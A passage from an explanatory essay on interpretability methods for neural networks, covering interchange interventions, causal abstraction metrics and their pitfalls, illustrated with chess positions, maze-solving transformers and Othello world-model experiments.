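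The last source isn't enough alone either. An output of 4 would rule out that L holds the attack, but it would fit both mobility and the rook's square. A researcher who had considered only the first two models would wrongly choose mobility. On ordinary boards, a network that holds the rook's square at L and computes the attack afterwards responds exactly as the attack model predicts. Such a network responds to the attack even though L doesn't hold it.

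For each pair of rival models, the test set must include at least one base input and source input for which the two models predict different outputs. If one rival is a base fact, such as the rook's square, some edits must change the target concept by changing other base facts. The researcher can check this before running the network, as with change vectors.

The output also has to be detailed enough to distinguish the hypotheses. Every prediction in the table is positive, so if the researcher recorded only whether White stands better, the three hypotheses would agree on every row.

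### Why the overall score can mislead

Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it relative to a probability distribution over interventions, which the researcher has to choose. If two high-level models predict different outputs on a share q of the tested swaps, their accuracies can't differ by more than q.

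That share can be tiny. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 boards have the rook on a1 and the rest have it on d1 or f1, as before. The models disagree only when the source is one of those 10 boards, so q is 1%. If the network follows the mobility model perfectly, the attack model still scores 99% overall, but 0% on the 10,000 pairs where the models disagree. It would be sensible to report the score on those pairs separately, along with the number of pairs.

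In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues paid special attention to *impactful* pairs, in which the swap changes the high-level model's own output. This is useful because a network that ignored the swap could still match the high-level model on the other pairs. But an impactful pair may not distinguish two rival models. With the rook on f1 in the source, for example, both models' outputs fall from 4 to 2. Discarding pairs that aren't impactful would also remove some useful tests. With the rook on d3 in the source, the attack model's output stays at 4, so the pair isn't impactful for that model, but it does distinguish the attack model from the mobility model.

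The same study looked for groups of inputs on which a high-level model holds without exception. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The high-level model was a tree that compares matching phrases and then combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the hardest test right, and an older type of network got 46%. For each phrase-level variable and each candidate location, the team swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. They linked two examples if the swap worked in both directions, then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other.

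For almost every variable, they found such a group with a significant number of examples for BERT, and a much smaller group for the other network. The swaps were also more selective than probes. For the relation between the two object phrases, probes succeeded at nearly every location, while swaps worked at only a few. This is decent evidence that BERT used intermediate results of roughly the proposed kind, at least for the examples in those groups, and the team claim no more than that.

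*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) develops this idea further by searching for the regions of the input space where an abstraction is fully faithful. For games, such a search can make the wrong model look faithful. If the network follows mobility and the researcher tests the attack model, the largest consistent group will be the 990 boards with the rook on d1 or f1. The attack model holds on all of them only because its predictions there match those of the mobility model. A consistent group is evidence for a model only to the extent that it includes pairs on which the rival models' predictions differ.

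### Can any network match any model?

The location L can be a set of directions spread over many neurons instead of a fixed set of neurons. Later methods search for such directions, and they have extended interchange interventions to large language models, as Asiaee recounts in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). But a match is weaker evidence when the researcher has more freedom in choosing the mapping.

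*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the mapping may be any function instead of a linear one, then under fairly weak assumptions one can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is, roughly, that different inputs always produce different activations. In a chess network, such activations contain enough information to reconstruct the whole board, so a flexible enough mapping can calculate the attack or the mobility from them even if the network never does. In experiments, non-linear mappings reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised networks.

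Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this, but assumes that networks store quantities linearly, and some may not. A more practical safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much better the trained one does. The researcher should also choose L on one set of boards and test it on others. Otherwise the researcher could reject each location where the swaps contradict the model as "not the right place", which is the same kind of circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues describe for interventions.

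*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses rival models more directly. Its networks take images of several digits, one of which acts as a pointer to another. The intended high-level model depends on whether a digit is 5 or more, but a network could use the digit's colour instead, and you can't tell which it uses from its accuracy on new images of the usual kind. The tests therefore replace a digit below 5 with one that is 5 or more (or the reverse), recolour a digit, or replace one of the network's internal values with the value from another image. For some of the networks, the intended model wrongly predicted the result of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

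Testing there continues until all the surviving models make the same prediction for every intervention up to a chosen size. A chess researcher could do the same, measuring size by the number of base facts an edit changes. But the procedure can only select among the models it starts with, so given just the attack and mobility models, it would never produce one based on the rook's square.

A match also doesn't show that L is the only place that matters. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a successful patch shows that changing a component is sufficient to shift the output, but not that the component is necessary or that no other route exists. For example, the network might compute the attack in two places, and a swap at either one could lower the value. Showing that L is necessary for a particular position requires ablating L, and showing that it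 is the only route requires ruling out the alternatives.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also requires internal states with the same high-level label to give the same output under intervention. In the rook example, the boards with the rook on f1 and a1 are both labelled "no attack". If the network represents the attack at L, swapping in activations from either board should lower the value to 2. If one swap gave 2 and the other 3.5, "turn off the attack" would be an ambiguous intervention on the network, just as "set the total cholesterol to medium" is for patients.

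### Changing the network instead of the board

Interchange interventions can produce combinations of quantities that no edit to the board can. On the base board, the rook has a clear path to an undefended bishop, so under the rules it attacks that bishop. Swapping in activations from the board with the pawn on e6 is meant to turn off the attack while the pieces stay where they are. A constraint like those Beckers and colleagues add to causal models would rule out that combination on a board, but the network's arithmetic doesn't prevent it. If the network represents attack and mobility in separate places, a researcher can change one without changing the other.

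Those places are hard to find because the researcher has to look for them using boards, on which the quantities are still coupled. If attack and mobility always change together in the boards used for the search, the researcher may find activations that hold mobility and label them "attack". The edit itself can also be imprecise, so an internal edit can be a fat-hand intervention too. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (2024) reviews evidence that many ways of editing internal representations have large unintended effects on other properties.

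In maze experiments by Spies and colleagues, simply comparing mazes also picked up path features, so the team used decision trees to reduce the problem. They studied two transformers, Stan and Terry, each with about 19 million parameters, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The models differ mainly in how they track the order of the text. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one that appeared with every connection.

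A decision tree can pick up a confound as easily as any other classifier, so the team's choice of where to apply the trees probably helped more. The text lists all the connections, separated by semicolons, before the start and the goal. The team applied the trees to the features at the semicolon directly after the connection in question. These transformers process text from left to right, so at that semicolon they haven't processed the start or the goal and can't represent the path between them. The order of the text therefore separates the connection from the path, even though the rules of the maze link them.

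The team also had evidence that did not depend on the trees. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's gather information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon after it. When the team replaced these heads' output with its average over 500 examples without the connection, the features the trees had selected changed.

### Switching connections on and off

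Spies and colleagues then edited the features and watched which route the transformers took. To switch a connection on, they set its feature to the highest value seen in a small dataset, and to switch it off, they set it to zero. They did this for 200 examples per connection and recorded a success when the transformer acted as if the maze had changed. They counted only examples that the transformer had got right before the edit.

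In Stan, switching a connection on worked in 35% of cases, while switching one off never worked. Switching connections on was also more effective in Terry. The team suggest that the transformers may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

Stan's results don't support that explanation. The tests of switching off used texts with an added connection, which are too long for Stan, so the comparison between on and off is confounded with input length. Terry's results are better evidence because Terry handles longer inputs better, but there are other possible reasons for the difference. For example, the transformer may keep a second record of the connection that remains when one feature goes to zero. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* raises a similar concern, that the original value of a property may still be recoverable after an edit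 meant to remove it.

The difference doesn't seem to be a general rule either. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) edited features for names and animals in language models. The edits suppressed the original concept in every model, but inserting a new one was harder, especially in models whose features overlapped more.

A success rate of 35% is still evidence that the transformer uses the feature, because a transformer that did not use it would hardly ever change its route in the predicted way. The other edits, about two in three, may have failed because the feature is only part of what represents the connection, or because the edits were too weak or too strong. In a further test, setting the feature to a fixed value of 10 mostly worked less well.

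Switching on a connection inside Stan also avoided lengthening the text, a side effect of the ordinary edit.

### Internal states that match no legal position

The training mazes had no loops, so when Spies and colleagues switched on a feature for one extra connection, they put the transformers in a state that no training maze would produce. Turning off the attack in the rook position goes further, because the resulting combination isn't possible on any board. One objection is that the later layers never processed such states during training, so their output may reflect a malfunction and not the feature's normal role. Coupling would then still be a problem, because the researcher could change one quantity alone but might not be able to interpret the result.

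The theory rules out some unrealistic edits, but not all. In the 2023 version, Geiger and colleagues map activations to a high-level value only if some real input produces them. This excludes arbitrary numbers at L, such as a feature set to ten times its usual maximum. But it doesn't require that a single input could produce both the activations at L and those in the rest of the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes agreement under interchange interventions as a constructive abstraction that holds only for a restricted set of input states. So even perfect agreement under swaps provides no evidence about internal states outside that set.

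In the network that adds three numbers, any sum of x and y can occur with any z, so impossible combinations don't arise as they can in chess. The patching experiments on Leela also combined activations from two boards, and some of those combinations may not match any position.

The best-known evidence on this question comes from Othello, where placing a disc flips lines of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the moves so far. Its input never included the board, so for this network the moves are the base facts and the board is derived from them. Changing one move in the list can change many discs or make later moves illegal. Li and colleagues instead used probes to find how the network represents each square, then edited the activations to change a single disc in the network's representation of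 the board.

In the Othello experiments of Li et al. (2023), half of the test edits produced boards that no legal sequence of moves can reach. The network's predictions still closely matched the moves that would be legal on the edited board, about as well as they did for reachable boards. This is strong evidence that an internal state can represent an impossible board and still have a sensible effect on the network's predictions. The probes were non-linear, which could raise the concern about flexible mappings, but Nanda (2023) later found that linear probes and linear edits also work.

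The result may not carry over to every output, however. Whether an Othello move is legal depends on the discs in a few lines, and the same rule applies to unreachable boards, so the network can still output a correct answer for them. But no rule determines the value of a chess position in which a rook on a clear file doesn't attack the bishop at the end of it. A network has no correct value to output for that position, and training doesn't push it to treat the state consistently.

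A success is therefore stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a failure is against it. If turning off the attack at L lowers the value by the predicted amount on many boards, a malfunction probably isn't the cause, since it would rarely produce the right number on so many boards. If the value changes in some other way, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the later layers may malfunction on the combination.

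A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing a source close to the base, so that the swapped activations differ as little as possible from the ones they replace. The board with the pawn on e6 differs from the original by one pawn move. It can also be used to compare the two kinds of edit. Running the network on that board turns off the attack legally but gives Black's king an escape square. Swapping only L turns off the attack without adding the escape square but may create an impossible state. The attack model predicts a value of 2 in both cases. If the network outputs 2 both times, neither the escape square nor the impossible state is likely to explain the result, because each is present in only one test.
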